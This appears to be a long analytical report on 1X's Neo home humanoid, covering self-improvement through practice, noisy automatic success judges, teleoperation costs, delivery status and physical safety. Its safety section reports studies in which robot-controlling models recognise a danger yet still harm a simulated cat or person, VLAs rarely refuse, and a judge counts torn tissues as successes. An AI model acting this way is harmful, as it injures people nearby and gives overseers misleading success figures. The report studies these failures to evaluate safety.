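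The second step is why the success rate has to be above zero. Every clip starts from fresh noise, so Neo would try slightly different motions without anyone planning them. But if the hand stops a centimetre short in every clip, a thousand attempts won't produce one good example. Neo failed all 30 attempts at drawing and all 30 at pouring, so 1X has not shown that either task meets the condition it set.

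### Two thousand attempts

If Neo succeeds 5% of the time, collecting 100 successful examples takes about 2,000 attempts, or 33 robot-hours at one minute per attempt. At a 1% success rate it would take 167 hours, and at 30%, Neo's rate with the tissue, it would take less than six.

The scene also has to be reset between attempts. The tissue box is an easy case, because pulling out one tissue usually leaves the next one sticking up. After a failed attempt at pouring cereal, someone has to sweep the table. Neo could in principle tidy up after itself, but Stanford AI Lab's *Self-Improving Robots* points out that resetting a scene can be as hard as the task. A robot that practises opening a door also has to be able to close it. At a 5% success rate, nearly every reset also follows a failure, which can leave objects such as a dropped dish in unpredictable places.

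If a person does each reset and it takes a minute, 100 successes take 33 hours of human work. An operator in a headset could record 100 demonstrations of a one-minute task in under two hours. Practice with human resets at this success rate therefore needs about 20 times as much labour as the teleoperation it is supposed to replace. The loop saves labour only if Neo can do most of the resetting or already succeeds fairly often. USC's *From Generalists to Specialists* argues that people cannot provide resets, labels and demonstrations fast enough to cover the variety of real environments, so robots will have to improve on their own.

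More robots would shorten the wait. If a thousand customers' Neos each opened a sliding door ten times a day, they would make 2,000 attempts in about five hours, and residents would close the doors again anyway. But few customers would put up with a robot that fails 19 times out of 20, and a failed attempt at ironing can scorch a shirt. Early practice would probably have to happen on 1X's own premises, with customers' robots joining in once a skill mostly works.

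1X wrote in June that the number of robots was no longer the bottleneck because its factory was running. In November, however, Koetsier (2026) still called Neo "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*. Researchers have started to study learning across such fleets. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes experiments with 96 robots that measure success on robots held out from training. 1X would need a similar check, because a Neo that gets better with one family's door may not have improved with anyone else's.

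The review *Physical AI* (2026) adds equipment wear and delayed feedback to the list of difficulties, and describes large-scale random exploration on physical robots as generally impractical. 1X's approach should waste fewer attempts than random exploration, because the video model generates a sensible-looking motion each time.

### Who decides whether it worked?

Of the 2,000 attempts, 1,900 fail. If the judge mistakes 5% of failures for successes, it adds 95 false successes to the 100 real ones, so about half of the recorded successes are false. This assumes that the judge recognises every real success. The same judge does much better when the robot does:

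| Neo's real success rate | Real successes in 2,000 attempts | Failures recorded as successes | Share of recorded successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 99 | 83% |
| 5% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 30% | 600 | 70 | 10% |
| 60% | 1,200 | 40 | 3% |

The loop is therefore most fragile at low success rates, which is where 1X proposes to start it.

A set of examples can still be useful when half of them are wrong, because only 5% of the original attempts were right. If the judge's errors are random, and the retrained model copies right and wrong attempts in the proportions recorded, Neo would succeed about half the time after one round. In the next round, about 95% of the attempts recorded as successes would be real successes.

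Repeated errors are worse. Suppose all 95 false successes show Neo tearing a corner off the tissue, and the judge passes this every time. The retrained model would tear the tissue in 49% of its attempts and pull it out properly in 51%, but the judge would report a success rate of 100%. More rounds would not fix this, because the judge would not reject any of the attempts that tear the tissue.

Automatic judges are not yet as good as the one in this example. The scoring model in GE-Sim 2.0 classified 87% of real videos correctly. If it misjudges successes and failures at the same rate, then in 2,000 attempts with a 5% success rate it would correctly identify 87 successes but also count 247 failures as successes. 1X's 2025 evaluator was about 71% accurate on the Shelf task, but it had to predict the outcome, which should be harder than judging a finished recording. 1X's January post does not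 describe a judge for finished attempts.

### Robots that have improved with practice

The best evidence that practice works comes from Physical Intelligence. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the company's π0.6 VLA that learns from its own attempts at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes.

Their method has to work out which parts of an attempt were good, since a failed attempt can contain a perfectly folded sleeve. People first label each attempt as a success or failure. A second network, the value function, then learns to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain until the task is done, with a large penalty for attempts that fail. The *advantage* of a stretch of N steps is the progress it made beyond what was expected:

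A = V(later) − V(now) − N

Here V is minus the estimated number of remaining steps. Suppose 1,000 steps remain and the robot works for 500 more. If 300 then remain, the advantage is −300 + 1,000 − 500 = 200, so the robot is ahead of schedule. If a sleeve slips and 900 remain instead, the advantage is −400.

The training software adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the text of each example, depending on whether the advantage is above a threshold. The model trains on all the examples, but on the robot it always receives the "positive" label. This lets the method use failures without teaching the robot to repeat them. The video model in the 2026 policy also takes text as input, so 1X could try adding the same labels to its captions.

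| Task | Practice in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts, no human corrections | Over 90% success after one round, 50% more items per hour after two |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up | 600 attempts, no human corrections | 97% success |
| Assembling cardboard boxes | 600 attempts alone, 360 with human corrections | About 90% success at folding and labelling, twice as many boxes per hour |

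Practice roughly halved the failure rate for making espresso and for more varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. 1X has not yet offered this kind of evidence for any of Neo's chores.

Unlike Neo, the robots started practising with a model that had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and then from more demonstrations of each task. Its success rate on T-shirts and shorts was already close to its highest before it practised, so practice mainly made it faster. Each attempt was limited to 200 seconds, so the two rounds took at most 33 hours of robot time, which is as long as Neo would need to collect its first 100 successes in the example above.

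Amin and colleagues also say that their system is not fully autonomous, because people judge the attempts, sometimes intervene, and reset the scene. The system does little to seek out new solutions, which they consider reasonable when the starting policy already does sensible things. Their results are strong evidence that practice can make a decent policy reliable, but much weaker evidence that it can fix a policy that nearly always fails.

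Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FreeAct*, combined generated video with practice, which is closer to 1X's plan. In simulation, their VLA had learned from demonstrations in one environment and succeeded only 2% of the time in another that looked quite different. They generated 20 clips per task in the new environment and translated them into codes for the gripper's movement. They chose these codes because an ordinary IDM was unreliable on clips from a video model not adapted to robots. Training on the clips raised success to 57%.

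The simulated robot then practised, a multimodal language model picked out its good attempts, and one round of training on those raised success from 57% to 74%. Mo and colleagues say practice corrected errors, such as misjudged depth, that generated video alone could not. This is encouraging for 1X because Neo makes the same kind of error when it reaches short of an object. However, success on one task fell from 82% to 56%, so 1X would have to keep retesting the chores Neo could already do. The language model's mistakes in picking good attempts also do far less harm when the robot starts at 57% success than when it starts at 5%.

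*Learning from Failure* (2026) describes a system similar to Neo's on a real robot. Its models learned first from about a million samples of human video, then from the robot's own attempts in two rounds of self-improvement. But the researchers began every task with 25 teleoperated demonstrations. In 1X's plan, the video model would have to supply the first successes instead. That is the most original part of the plan, and nobody seems to have tested it on a physical humanoid.

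### Practising in generated video

Some of the practice could take place inside a world model, where nothing breaks and resetting a task takes no work. *EVO-WAM* describes world-action models that generate their own attempts at new tasks, check that each attempt completes the task and that its commands match the video, and train on the attempts that pass. No robot moves during this training, but the researchers report better performance on long tasks with a real robot.

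A model that trains on its own predictions can also reinforce its own mistakes. If it predicts that a tissue will stick to a hand 1 cm away, more generated practice won't correct that error. Errors also accumulate as the video continues, so the system in *RISE* (2026) generates at most two consecutive steps from any recorded situation.

*Rollback* (2026) describes a way to limit this problem by alternating between the two kinds of practice. The software returns to an earlier decision in the world model, compares several ways of continuing, and trains the policy on the better ones. Attempts on a real robot then update both the policy and the world model. The success rate was about 11 percentage points higher than with a version of RISE on each of three tasks: extracting a block, tossing a ball and tabletop curling. After eight hours of training with one robot, the policy beat the average human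 player at tossing and curling. This is impressive, although a curling shot has a clear score, unlike a chore such as ironing a shirt.

Robots could also learn without generated video. Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that they should learn by trial and error in traditional physics simulators and then transfer the skill to reality. Such a simulator tracks the exact position of every object, which makes it easy to judge each attempt and reset the scene. But many of Neo's chores involve cloth, water or loose cereal, which are hard to simulate, so the approach looks better suited to sliding doors than to shirts. Stanford's course slides *RL for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describe trial-and-error learning for large robot models as an open research problem.

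1X could test its claim without a fleet. It could measure how often Neo opens a sliding door, let it practise without demonstrations, and retrain the model. It could then measure again, both on that door and on doors Neo had never tried. If success rose from 5% to 15%, about 140 attempts before and 140 after would usually be enough to detect the improvement. At one minute per attempt, each set would take about 2 hours and 20 minutes of robot time. The scorers should not know which version is running, a safeguard the January tests lacked.

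### The World Model Lab

On 4 June 2026, 1X announced the 1X World Model Lab, a research group under Sam Sinha. Sinha had been a founding research scientist at Luma AI, which develops image and video generators. The lab plans to pretrain its own video models, whereas the 2026 policy adapts an existing one.

Its thesis is that "robotics is not a fine-tuning problem". The January recipe used recordings of Neo last, whereas the lab wants robot data in the mixture from the beginning. In Koetsier's *1X Launches Humanoid Robot World Model Lab*, Børnich similarly argues that AI breakthroughs come from giving models the right data in the right order and that treating robot data as an afterthought is a mistake.

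The planned data mixture combines web media, first-person video of people, simulation, recordings of remotely operated robots, and "on-policy" data, which are recordings of Neo acting under its own control. After that, 1X wants to use deployed robots to collect more data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of its actions. Only the on-policy data and this last stage would involve Neo teaching itself. In January, 1X had contrasted its model with older ones that depend on data from human operators. Five months later, its plan still included operator data, which is sensible if operators can show Neo skills that it would rarely find by practising.

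The evidence for the thesis is mixed. GE-Act depended on earlier training with robot recordings, which supports using such data early. But LingBot-VA 2.0, which Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch, did only slightly better in simulation than its predecessor. 1X's own January result, in which Neo ironed part of a shirt, came from fine-tuning on 70 hours of robot data. Fine-tuning evidently works to some extent, but 1X is betting that its gains will level off.

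Robot data can matter in pretraining only if there is enough of it. The robot data 1X used in January, at most 470 hours, would make up under 0.05% of a dataset that also included a million hours of web video, roughly what Meta used for V-JEPA 2. Engineers can repeat the robot recordings to give them more weight, but a model gains less from seeing the same hours again than from seeing new ones. The lab therefore needs a large fleet of Neos that produce useful recordings, ideally without an operator controlling each robot.

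Pretraining in-house also means that Neo no longer improves whenever other developers' models do, which was part of the appeal of video models for 1X. A lab that trains its own model can still copy published methods, but it has to pay for the training and keep up with companies that only train models.

The June announcement contained no experiments, and the lab does not appear to have published any research since.

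## Who will be operating Neo in customers' homes?

In its first customers' homes, Neo will probably do a few simple chores by itself and need a 1X employee to operate it for most of the others. For the simple chores, it uses a small model called Redwood, which runs on a computer inside the robot. The 2026 policy is a research system, and a 1X spokesperson told TechCrunch in January 2026 that it doesn't let today's Neos do a new task straight from a prompt.

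### The offer

In the post that opened orders on 28 October 2025, 1X's Jang and colleagues offered Neo for $20,000 with priority delivery in 2026, or for $499 a month with later delivery on a date they did not specify. Deliveries would start mainly in the United States and expand to other countries from 2027. The monthly plan has a six-month minimum, according to Merritt, and 1X asks for a refundable $200 deposit. After 40 months, a subscriber would have paid about as much as a buyer.

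1X says its first year's production of more than 10,000 robots sold out in five days. That is a lot of interest in a robot at this price, but the deposits are refundable, so customers can still back out. Ten thousand deposits come to $2 million, compared with $200 million if every customer pays the full price. 1X can't know how many will until it asks for the rest of the money.

The launch post says that from the first day Neo should open the door for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. It also mentions folding laundry as a chore Neo automates. But on the product page, 1X uses "Get the door" as its example of autonomy and "Laundry" as its example of a job for Expert Mode. So 1X expects to use people for one of the chores customers probably want most.

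Børnich has promised more than 1X does on its product page, which offers early owners "basic autonomy". According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, he said Neo would do "most of the things in your home autonomously" when it shipped, although the quality would vary at first. Both statements could be true if opening doors and switching off lights make up most of what Neo does, but few customers would understand his promise that way.

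### Redwood

In June 2025, 1X introduced Redwood, a vision-language-action model (VLA), as the model it would deploy to homes. If someone asks Neo to bring a bottle from the kitchen, a language model outside the robot works out the goal from the conversation. Another program turns that goal into a list of numbers, which Redwood combines with the camera image and the positions and forces in Neo's joints. Redwood then outputs commands for the arms, hands, legs and pelvis about five times a second.

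| | Redwood (June 2025) | 2026 policy (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 160 million parameters | 14 billion for the video model alone |
| Where it runs | Inside Neo | On a server with several GPUs |
| When it takes in a new image | About five times a second | Once per five-second clip |
| Information about force | Forces in the joints | None |
| Walking | Yes | Not tested in January |
| New tasks | Needs robot recordings of similar tasks | Can attempt them from a text prompt |

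Redwood has several advantages for a home robot. If the bottle slips, Redwood can respond to the next image. It can also plan walking and grasping together, so it can position Neo to suit the grasp, whereas a separate navigation program might park Neo where its arm can't reach the bottle. 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) describes Neo bracing one hand against a wall while pulling open a heavy door.

1X says running the model inside the robot lets Neo work in basements and in homes with poor internet connections. This applies only partly to spoken requests, because the language model that interprets them runs outside the robot.

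A model this small can't memorise many situations, so 1X trains Redwood to predict where Neo's hands and the relevant objects are in the picture, as well as which commands to send. Redwood learns to locate hands and objects from both failed and successful attempts, but learns commands only from successful ones. A missed grasp can therefore help it learn where the bottle was without teaching it to miss.

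The training data came from teleoperated and autonomous recordings of EVE and Neo, some of them made in employees' homes. 1X shows Redwood grasping unfamiliar bottles from several places in one continuous take, but gives no success rates. That makes it hard to tell how reliably Neo can fetch a bottle, let alone how many other chores Redwood can do.

### What the January announcement changed

A 1X spokesperson told TechCrunch that Neo collects video connected with a prompt. 1X uses the video to improve the shared world model, then sends the improved model to all the robots. Someone who asks Neo to iron a shirt today might therefore benefit from that request only after a later software update. A customer could reasonably expect Neo to iron the shirt when asked, because 1X's press release said the world model lets Neo "turn any request into an AI capability on demand".

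This doesn't contradict 1X's research results, because the spokesperson was talking about what Neos could do for users at the time. 1X didn't clearly separate the two in its press release, and still didn't on its website in August, where it called the world model Neo's "cognitive core" and invited visitors to "watch it attempt the task entirely autonomously". The word "attempt" is accurate. On the same page, 1X also described Redwood as the model it would deploy to homes.

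Reliability is one obvious reason to keep the 2026 policy out of the product, since Neo pulled a tissue from its box only 30% of the time with a single clip. Cost may be another. One hour of movement takes 720 clips, which take 2.4 hours to compute at 12 seconds each. If the server has four GPUs that cost $3 an hour each, that comes to about $29, compared with $25 for a human operator earning $25 an hour. Neo would also need 3.4 hours to complete that hour of movement, which is most of a four-hour battery charge.

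The number of GPUs and their price are assumptions, and the computing cost should fall quickly. A speedup like DreamZero's would bring it below a dollar an hour. But at January's speed, the world model might not have saved 1X any money even if it had worked every time.

### Expert Mode

To use Expert Mode, the customer lists chores and books a time. A 1X employee wears a virtual-reality headset to see through Neo's cameras and moves its arms with two hand controllers. Customers can limit when operators connect and what they may do.

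When The Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern tried Neo before orders opened, a person controlled the robot throughout as it fetched a bottle of water, loaded a dishwasher and folded clothes. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes her account, in which Neo took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. Earlier that year, a teleoperated Neo also performed almost continuously at NVIDIA's GTC conference, according to The Robot Report.

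1X had introduced Redwood, its autonomous software, months before the trial, but it used an operator for everything. This suggests that Redwood wasn't dependable enough at these chores to demonstrate to a reporter. Neo may still have been able to do some things alone, and the trial is too old to tell us much about its abilities in December 2026. 1X has not yet given the public a comparable trial without an operator.

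Daring Fireball was much harsher, calling the product "nothing but a scam" and predicting that 1X would never make it autonomous enough to be practical. The January tests count somewhat against that prediction, although making a few strokes with an iron is much easier than doing the laundry.

The robot was only partly responsible for the slow trial. Operators using ordinary controllers can't feel whether Neo is touching a towel or a wine glass, so careful ones move slowly. Autonomous software could eventually be faster than the operators it learns from, because it can use joint forces that they can't feel.

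1X's descriptions of the service also leave open how much work the operator does. The company says in one place that an expert will "guide" Neo and in another that one will "remotely supervise" it. In the Journal's trial, the operator controlled every movement, which takes one person per robot. Supervision could mean that one person watches several robots and steps in when one gets stuck. This difference greatly affects what the service costs.

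### What the operators cost

Assuming an operator costs $25 an hour in wages and overheads, a $499 monthly subscription pays for about 20 hours of their time a month, or 40 minutes a day. In a month, the operator could fold about 600 shirts at two minutes each, but no money would be left to cover the cost of the robot.

1X hasn't published what a Neo costs to build. If the $20,000 price is used as a stand-in and spread over five years, the robot costs $333 a month. The following table shows what would be left of the subscription if Neo did one hour of chores a day, or 30 hours a month:

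| Share of the work Neo does alone | Operator hours a month | Operator cost | Left from $499 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | $750 | −$251 |
| 50% | 15 | $375 | $124 |
| 80% | 6 | $150 | $349 |
| 95% | 1.5 | $38 | $461 |

On these assumptions, Neo has to do almost 80% of the work alone before the subscription covers both the operator and the robot. Repairs, servers and the time operators spend waiting between jobs would raise that figure, while a cheaper robot or lower wages would reduce it.

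If one operator could supervise four robots at once, the cost of fully assisted chores would fall from $750 to about $188 a month. This would save 1X as much as having Neo do 75% of the work alone. The company might therefore make the service affordable well before Neo is fully autonomous, as long as the robots rarely get stuck at the same time.

Customers who buy Neo, by contrast, pay once but may want help for years. The full $20,000 would pay for 800 operator hours, or a little over two years at an hour a day, again leaving nothing to cover the cost of the robot. 1X's product page lists no fee for Expert Mode and no limit on its use. The company will probably need one or the other if its first buyers rely on operators for long.

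If 10,000 robots each needed an hour of full control a day, 1X would need 1,250 operators working eight-hour shifts every day, or about 1,750 employees working five days a week. They would cost about $91 million a year, while subscriptions for all the robots would bring in about $60 million. Booking lets the company spread laundry over the day instead of hiring enough people for a rush at six in the evening.

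华尔街见闻's *孙正义携60亿美元杀回人形机器人赛道*, a Chinese article about 1X's finances, makes the same argument without the arithmetic: operators raise costs and customers won't put up with remote help for long, so Neo's success depends on how quickly its need for operators falls. The article seems right about costs, but customers may be more patient than it suggests, since they may care more about having their laundry folded than about who folded it.

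### Has anyone received a Neo?

1X opened a factory in Hayward, California, in spring 2026. It planned to make more than 10,000 Neos in the first year and to reach 100,000 by the end of 2027. Some headlines that spring said shipping had begun, and a description in *Dezeen In Depth features an America's first mail-order servant robot* (Bah, 2026) could easily give the same impression.

Later reports contradict this. In July, Mielnik still expected Neo to reach American homes at the end of the year, with operators controlling it at first (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, 2026). On 29 August, 凤凰网's *豪掷400亿元！孙正义惨亏割肉后，又“接盘”机器人了* (2026) stated that 1X had not delivered any robots to customers.

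In October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра published *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), whose title means "Humanoids have finally come to apartments, but with one awkward catch". The catch is the operator in a headset. The title seems to announce that the robots are already in homes, but the article's summary says only that Neo is on sale, which had been true for a year. On 3 November, Koetsier still described deliveries as something Børnich had promised for that year.

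1X had probably not delivered a Neo to any customer by early November, and there appear to have been no reliable reports of a delivery since. Some employees have had Neos in their homes since at least 2025, which may partly explain the confusion. Employees have also taken home heads from defective robots. In a video that Koetsier describes, one of these heads is asked to pick a film and starts *The Lord of the Rings* on the television without an operator.

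1X also changed Neo's hands while customers were waiting. In October 2025, it advertised hands with 22 degrees of freedom, meaning the joints can move in 22 independent ways. The hands it presented in July 2026 have 25, and 1X showed them screwing in a light bulb, picking up coins and pouring tea. If customers' robots have these hands, they should be able to do more delicate work than the Neo that Stern tried, at least with an operator.

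Because the old recordings show different hands, 1X would probably have to record new data for both parts of the 2026 policy before using it with the new hands. The arms haven't necessarily changed, so the company may not have to start over completely.

1X needs money to pay operators until Neo can work autonomously. On 27 August, The Information's *SoftBank in Talks to Buy Majority Stake in Humanoid Maker 1X* reported that the Japanese group SoftBank was negotiating to buy the stake at a valuation of about $6 billion. According to 凤凰网, that was over seven times 1X's valuation in January 2025, but below the valuation at its last share sale. In 2025, 1X had tried to raise $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion but got less than half of the money.

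Neither company appears to have announced a deal by early December. In the meantime, SoftBank invested in another humanoid maker, Munich-based Agile Robots, which planned to make about 2,000 humanoids in 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots at $8.5B*). The investment doesn't mean the talks with 1X failed, because SoftBank already owned parts of several robotics companies and could want both.

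On the assumptions above, operators for 10,000 subscribed robots would cost $31 million a year more than the subscriptions bring in, which a company with rich investors could afford for a while. With 100,000 robots, the gap would be over $300 million a year. If Neo doesn't become more autonomous, meeting the factory's production target would worsen 1X's finances.

### What the operators teach Neo

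Every hour of Expert Mode also produces an hour of training data from a real home. eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help* reports that Redwood learns this way, by repeating what people do through teleoperation. Børnich told the Journal, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better."

Ten thousand robots, each getting an hour of help a day, would record 10,000 hours of data daily if customers allowed it. At that rate, collecting the 70 hours of Neo recordings used for the January video model would take about ten minutes. Customers would also pay for much of this. If an operator fully controls a robot for an hour a day, the $499 subscription covers two thirds of the $750 operator bill, whereas 1X pays the whole bill when it records data in its own offices.

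The variety of the data may matter more than its volume. Ten thousand homes contain thousands of different washing machines, compared with a few in an office. Oitzman (2025), in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*, reports that Børnich considers the shortage of robot data easier to solve in homes than in factories or warehouses. This is plausible for a home robot, provided that 1X can get enough Neos into homes before the operators become too expensive.

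This data could make the 2026 policy less important, because a large fleet with operators would produce many demonstrations of common chores. DreamZero's lead over VLAs mostly disappeared after 12 to 40 hours of practice on one task, and Expert Mode could provide that much laundry folding in a morning. Redwood, or a larger VLA, might then learn to fold laundry well without generating any video.

The world model should help most with chores that few people ask for. If one customer wants Neo to water an orchid with an unusual can, nobody will have recorded 40 hours of that task, but the web has plenty of footage of people watering plants. A sensible arrangement would have Redwood do the common chores, the world model try the rare ones, and an operator take over when both fail. 1X hasn't said that it plans to do this.

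Expert Mode could also supply the touch data that web video lacks, because the sensors in Neo's new hands measure pressure even though the operator doesn't feel it. So 1X may still want operators for delicate work, even if video eventually replaces most demonstrations.

### How to tell whether the world model is taking over

The most useful number would be how many minutes of operator time Neo needs for each hour of completed chores in customers' homes. If it fell from 50 to 10, people would clearly be doing less of the work, but the world model might not be the reason. Redwood could have improved by copying the operators, or 1X could have limited Expert Mode to save money. Customers might also have stopped asking for the chores that Neo does badly.

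1X could tell these explanations apart with an experiment. In a random half of the homes, Neo would try Redwood first and then call an operator. In the other half, it would try the world model before calling anyone. If Neo completed 50% of chores without a person in the first group and 60% in the second, about 390 chores in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. 1X would need somewhat more because chores in the same home tend to succeed or fail together, but a fleet of a few hundred robots could attempt that many within days.

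The experiment should keep separate counts for chores that no operator has demonstrated and chores that operators have done many times. If the world model helped only with the familiar chores, an ordinary VLA could probably learn to do the same. Fewer calls for help with unfamiliar chores would be much better evidence for what 1X claimed in January.

Customers could check part of this if Neo's app recorded who or what controlled the robot during each chore. An entry might read "Laundry: operator, 38 minutes" or "Watering can: world model, two attempts". 1X must already know when its employees are connected, so it could add this log before the first Neo ships.

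## What are the safety and privacy risks?

When a 1X employee guides Neo, they see the room through the robot's cameras and can stop the arm if a child runs past. The 2026 policy can run without anyone watching, which is better for the household's privacy but removes the person who would notice that something is about to go wrong.

### Brushing someone's hair

The January demonstration in which Neo brushed a person's hair shows the physical risks. Because of the computing time, the policy's only image of the person's head is 12 seconds old when the brush starts to move and 17 seconds old when the stroke ends. An adult who knows about this delay can sit still, but a toddler can cross the room in that time, and Neo will finish the stroke even if the toddler reaches for the brush.

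1X claims in its press release that the world model keeps its "composure amid rapid environmental shifts". That claim can only be true of the January policy when the changes happen between one clip and the next.

Errors in the generated video can also matter more near a person. Most footage of hair-brushing probably shows the brush gliding through, so the model will tend to generate that. A person who hits a knot feels the tug and stops, but the policy gets no signal from Neo's fingertips. A small depth error that would make Neo miss a cup could push the bristles into someone's ear.

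Neo is strong enough to pose a safety risk. 1X says the hands it presented in July have a wrist torque of 17.75 newton-metres. At a brush head 20 cm from the wrist, that torque produces a force of about 89 newtons, roughly the weight of a 9 kg object. 1X can limit the force in software, and presumably does, but it has not published a limit for contact with people.

1X has at least tried hair-brushing, but if customers can type anything, they will ask for tasks that nobody at 1X has tested. Even for the tested tasks, we can learn little about rare accidents from so few attempts. If none of the 240 attempts in the main January test would have hurt anybody, the true accident rate could still be as high as 1.2% per clip (0.988²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 720 clips per hour of movement, that would be about nine accidents an hour. The real rate is surely much lower, but 1X would need about 3,000 hours of movement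 without an accident to show that it is below one per 1,000 hours.

### What a light, soft body can prevent

1X tries to reduce the risk of injury mainly by giving Neo a light body. The Robot Report compared Neo's planned weight of 25 kg with 57 kg for Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 and 70 kg for Figure 02. The current Neo weighs 30 kg. If it topples over, it releases at most about 250 joules, compared with about 580 for a 70 kg robot of the same height. This is an advantage, but 250 joules is also the energy of a 5 kg weight after a five-metre fall, and it could badly hurt a small child.

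The padding spreads a blow over a larger area, and the low gear ratios let a person push the arm away. These are physical properties that anyone with a robot and a force gauge could check. 1X's claims go further than the published evidence in some places:

| 1X's answer | What supports it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Low weight | Published weight | Tests of Neo falling near or onto a dummy |
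| Soft covering | Visible design | Measurements of force and pressure in a collision |
| Low-energy tendon drives | Published gear ratios for the hands | Limits on speed and force near people |
| No pinch points | Børnich's statement about an earlier prototype | An independent inspection of the current robot |
| A model that can foresee accidents | Tests of how well it predicts task success | Tests of how well it predicts injuries |

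Neo is light, but according to Oitzman it can lift 70 kg and carry 25 kg, so a dropped load may do more damage than the robot bumping into someone. Its soft skin also wouldn't prevent burns from hot tools such as the iron or steamer it used in January.

The covering is partly meant to reassure people. In eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* (2026), designer Danny Chambers says that 1X wants Neo to "feel safe in your house", like a couch rather than a refrigerator. But a robot that feels this safe may tempt parents to leave a child alone with it. 1X eventually wants Neo to help elderly people and people with disabilities, who may find it harder to get out of its way.

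### Can the model foresee an accident?

1X also presents prediction as a way to make robots safer. In its 2025 post on the evaluator, 1X writes that it must predict Redwood's behavior to deploy it "safely and reliably". In an interview published by NVIDIA, Børnich discusses both robot safety and how world models let a robot search backwards from its goal. The safety argument is that a robot that can foresee an accident can choose another path.

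The world model could help Neo avoid accidents, but only if it predicts the accident, another program recognises it as one, and the robot has an alternative. The 2025 evaluator predicted only whether a task would succeed, so a perfectly ironed shirt could still earn a high score even if Neo burned the hand holding it flat. The evaluator also tended to overestimate success, which could hide a collision.

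The January policy doesn't search for the safest path. 1X tried picking the best of eight clips, but it did so to raise the success rate, not to avoid injuries.

1X could use padded dummies to test its claim that the model can foresee the results of Neo's movements. It would place a dummy where Neo's arm might hit it, have the model predict the result, and compare the predictions with what happened. A useful model would predict most of the collisions and select a different movement when one was available. 1X has not published such a test.

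### How researchers test for harm

A high success rate does not show that a policy is safe. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checked simulated robots for problems such as pressing too hard or disturbing nearby objects. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks on average, but broke a safety rule in 18–28% of episodes. In simulated kitchens, 38–56% of successful attempts broke at least one safety rule. 1X's January figures measure only success, so an attempt in which Neo opened the door but knocked over a vase might have counted as a success.

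Other tests check whether a robot declines a dangerous request. *HazardArena* (2026) pairs safe and unsafe versions of a scene that require the same movement, which distinguishes a policy that recognises danger from one that can't do the task. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) covers 13 categories of risk, including excessive force, working too close to heat, contradictory instructions and objects hidden from view.

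The most relevant results for a home robot come from *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 91 dangerous household scenes in a simulator, such as an open microwave with a cat in the path of its door. They tested eight VLAs and twelve vision-language models in these scenes. The vision-language models controlled the robot through simple commands such as "pick" and "place".

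When asked directly, ten of the twelve vision-language models judged more than 87% of the instructions risky, but only two refused in more than 70% of episodes when controlling the robot. Across all twelve, 37% of episodes ended in harm, and in about half of those the model never mentioned the danger or the victim. GPT-6 Astra recognised that closing the microwave was risky and planned to stay clear of the cat, but still hit the cat.

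The VLAs almost never refused, and when they caused little harm, it was mostly because they were bad at the tasks. When Chang and colleagues trained one of them, π0.5, on harmless demonstrations of similar tasks, it completed more of the safe tasks, but its harm rate rose from 19% to 35%. Neo could follow the same pattern. As 1X makes the policy better at carrying out requests, it will also get better at carrying out dangerous ones, unless 1X teaches it when to stop.

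A filter that reads only the prompt would miss many of these cases, because a request like "Close the microwave" sounds ordinary. The vision-language models caused harm in 50% of episodes when only the picture showed the danger, compared with 25% when the original instruction stated it.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an approach in *ROBOSHACKLES* that could work well for a system like Neo's. They couldn't ethically film robots injuring people, so they edited dangers into real pictures of robot arms and had a video model generate what happened next. In one type of scene, the arm threatens a human hand with a knife. They then used a mix of these clips and safe demonstrations to train a policy called WoG to stay still in dangerous scenes. The share of dangerous scenes in which it moved fell from 98.9% to 9.7%.

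The test counts any real movement as unsafe, even moving the knife away, so a policy that never moved would score perfectly. Still, the drop is large. 1X could train its video model in a similar way, so that a dangerous prompt produces a clip of Neo standing still. The IDM never receives the prompt, so the refusal would have to come from the video or a separate filter.

Yin and colleagues' video model also generated the harmful scenes because it was prompted to. The 2026 policy would use such a clip as a plan for the robot's actions, so a harmful prompt could lead to physical harm. 1X's January post does not describe a filter for harmful prompts.

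### Should the owner approve the video first?

Since the 2026 policy generates a video before Neo moves, 1X could show the owner that video and wait for approval. This would catch mistakes about what the owner wanted. For example, if the video shows Neo bringing a brush towards someone's face, the owner could reject it.

A convincing generated clip is weak evidence that the robot's movement will go well. Even when 1X executed the best of eight clips, Neo failed to pull out the tissue in 55% of attempts. The clip also doesn't show how hard Neo grips or anything outside the camera's view.

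Waiting for approval makes the starting picture even older. If the owner spends five seconds watching the clip, the picture is at least 17 seconds old by the time Neo starts to move. An hour of movement would also require an hour of watching, and most people would soon approve clips without paying attention.

The preview would be more useful if Neo asked for approval only when a person, a pet, heat or something sharp was involved. A separate model could make the first check, because Chang and colleagues found that most models recognised danger much more reliably when judging a request than when carrying it out. The check would also have to let harmless requests through, or owners would turn it off.

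The generated video could also serve as a safety check while Neo is moving. It shows what the camera should record at each moment, so a simple program could compare it with the real footage and stop the arm when they differ too much, for example if a cat appears on the ironing board. Generated video never matches reality exactly, so 1X would have to find a threshold that stops the arm for a cat but not for every shadow. The check seems worth trying because it needs no new clip and could react much faster than replanning.

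### Which safety standards apply?

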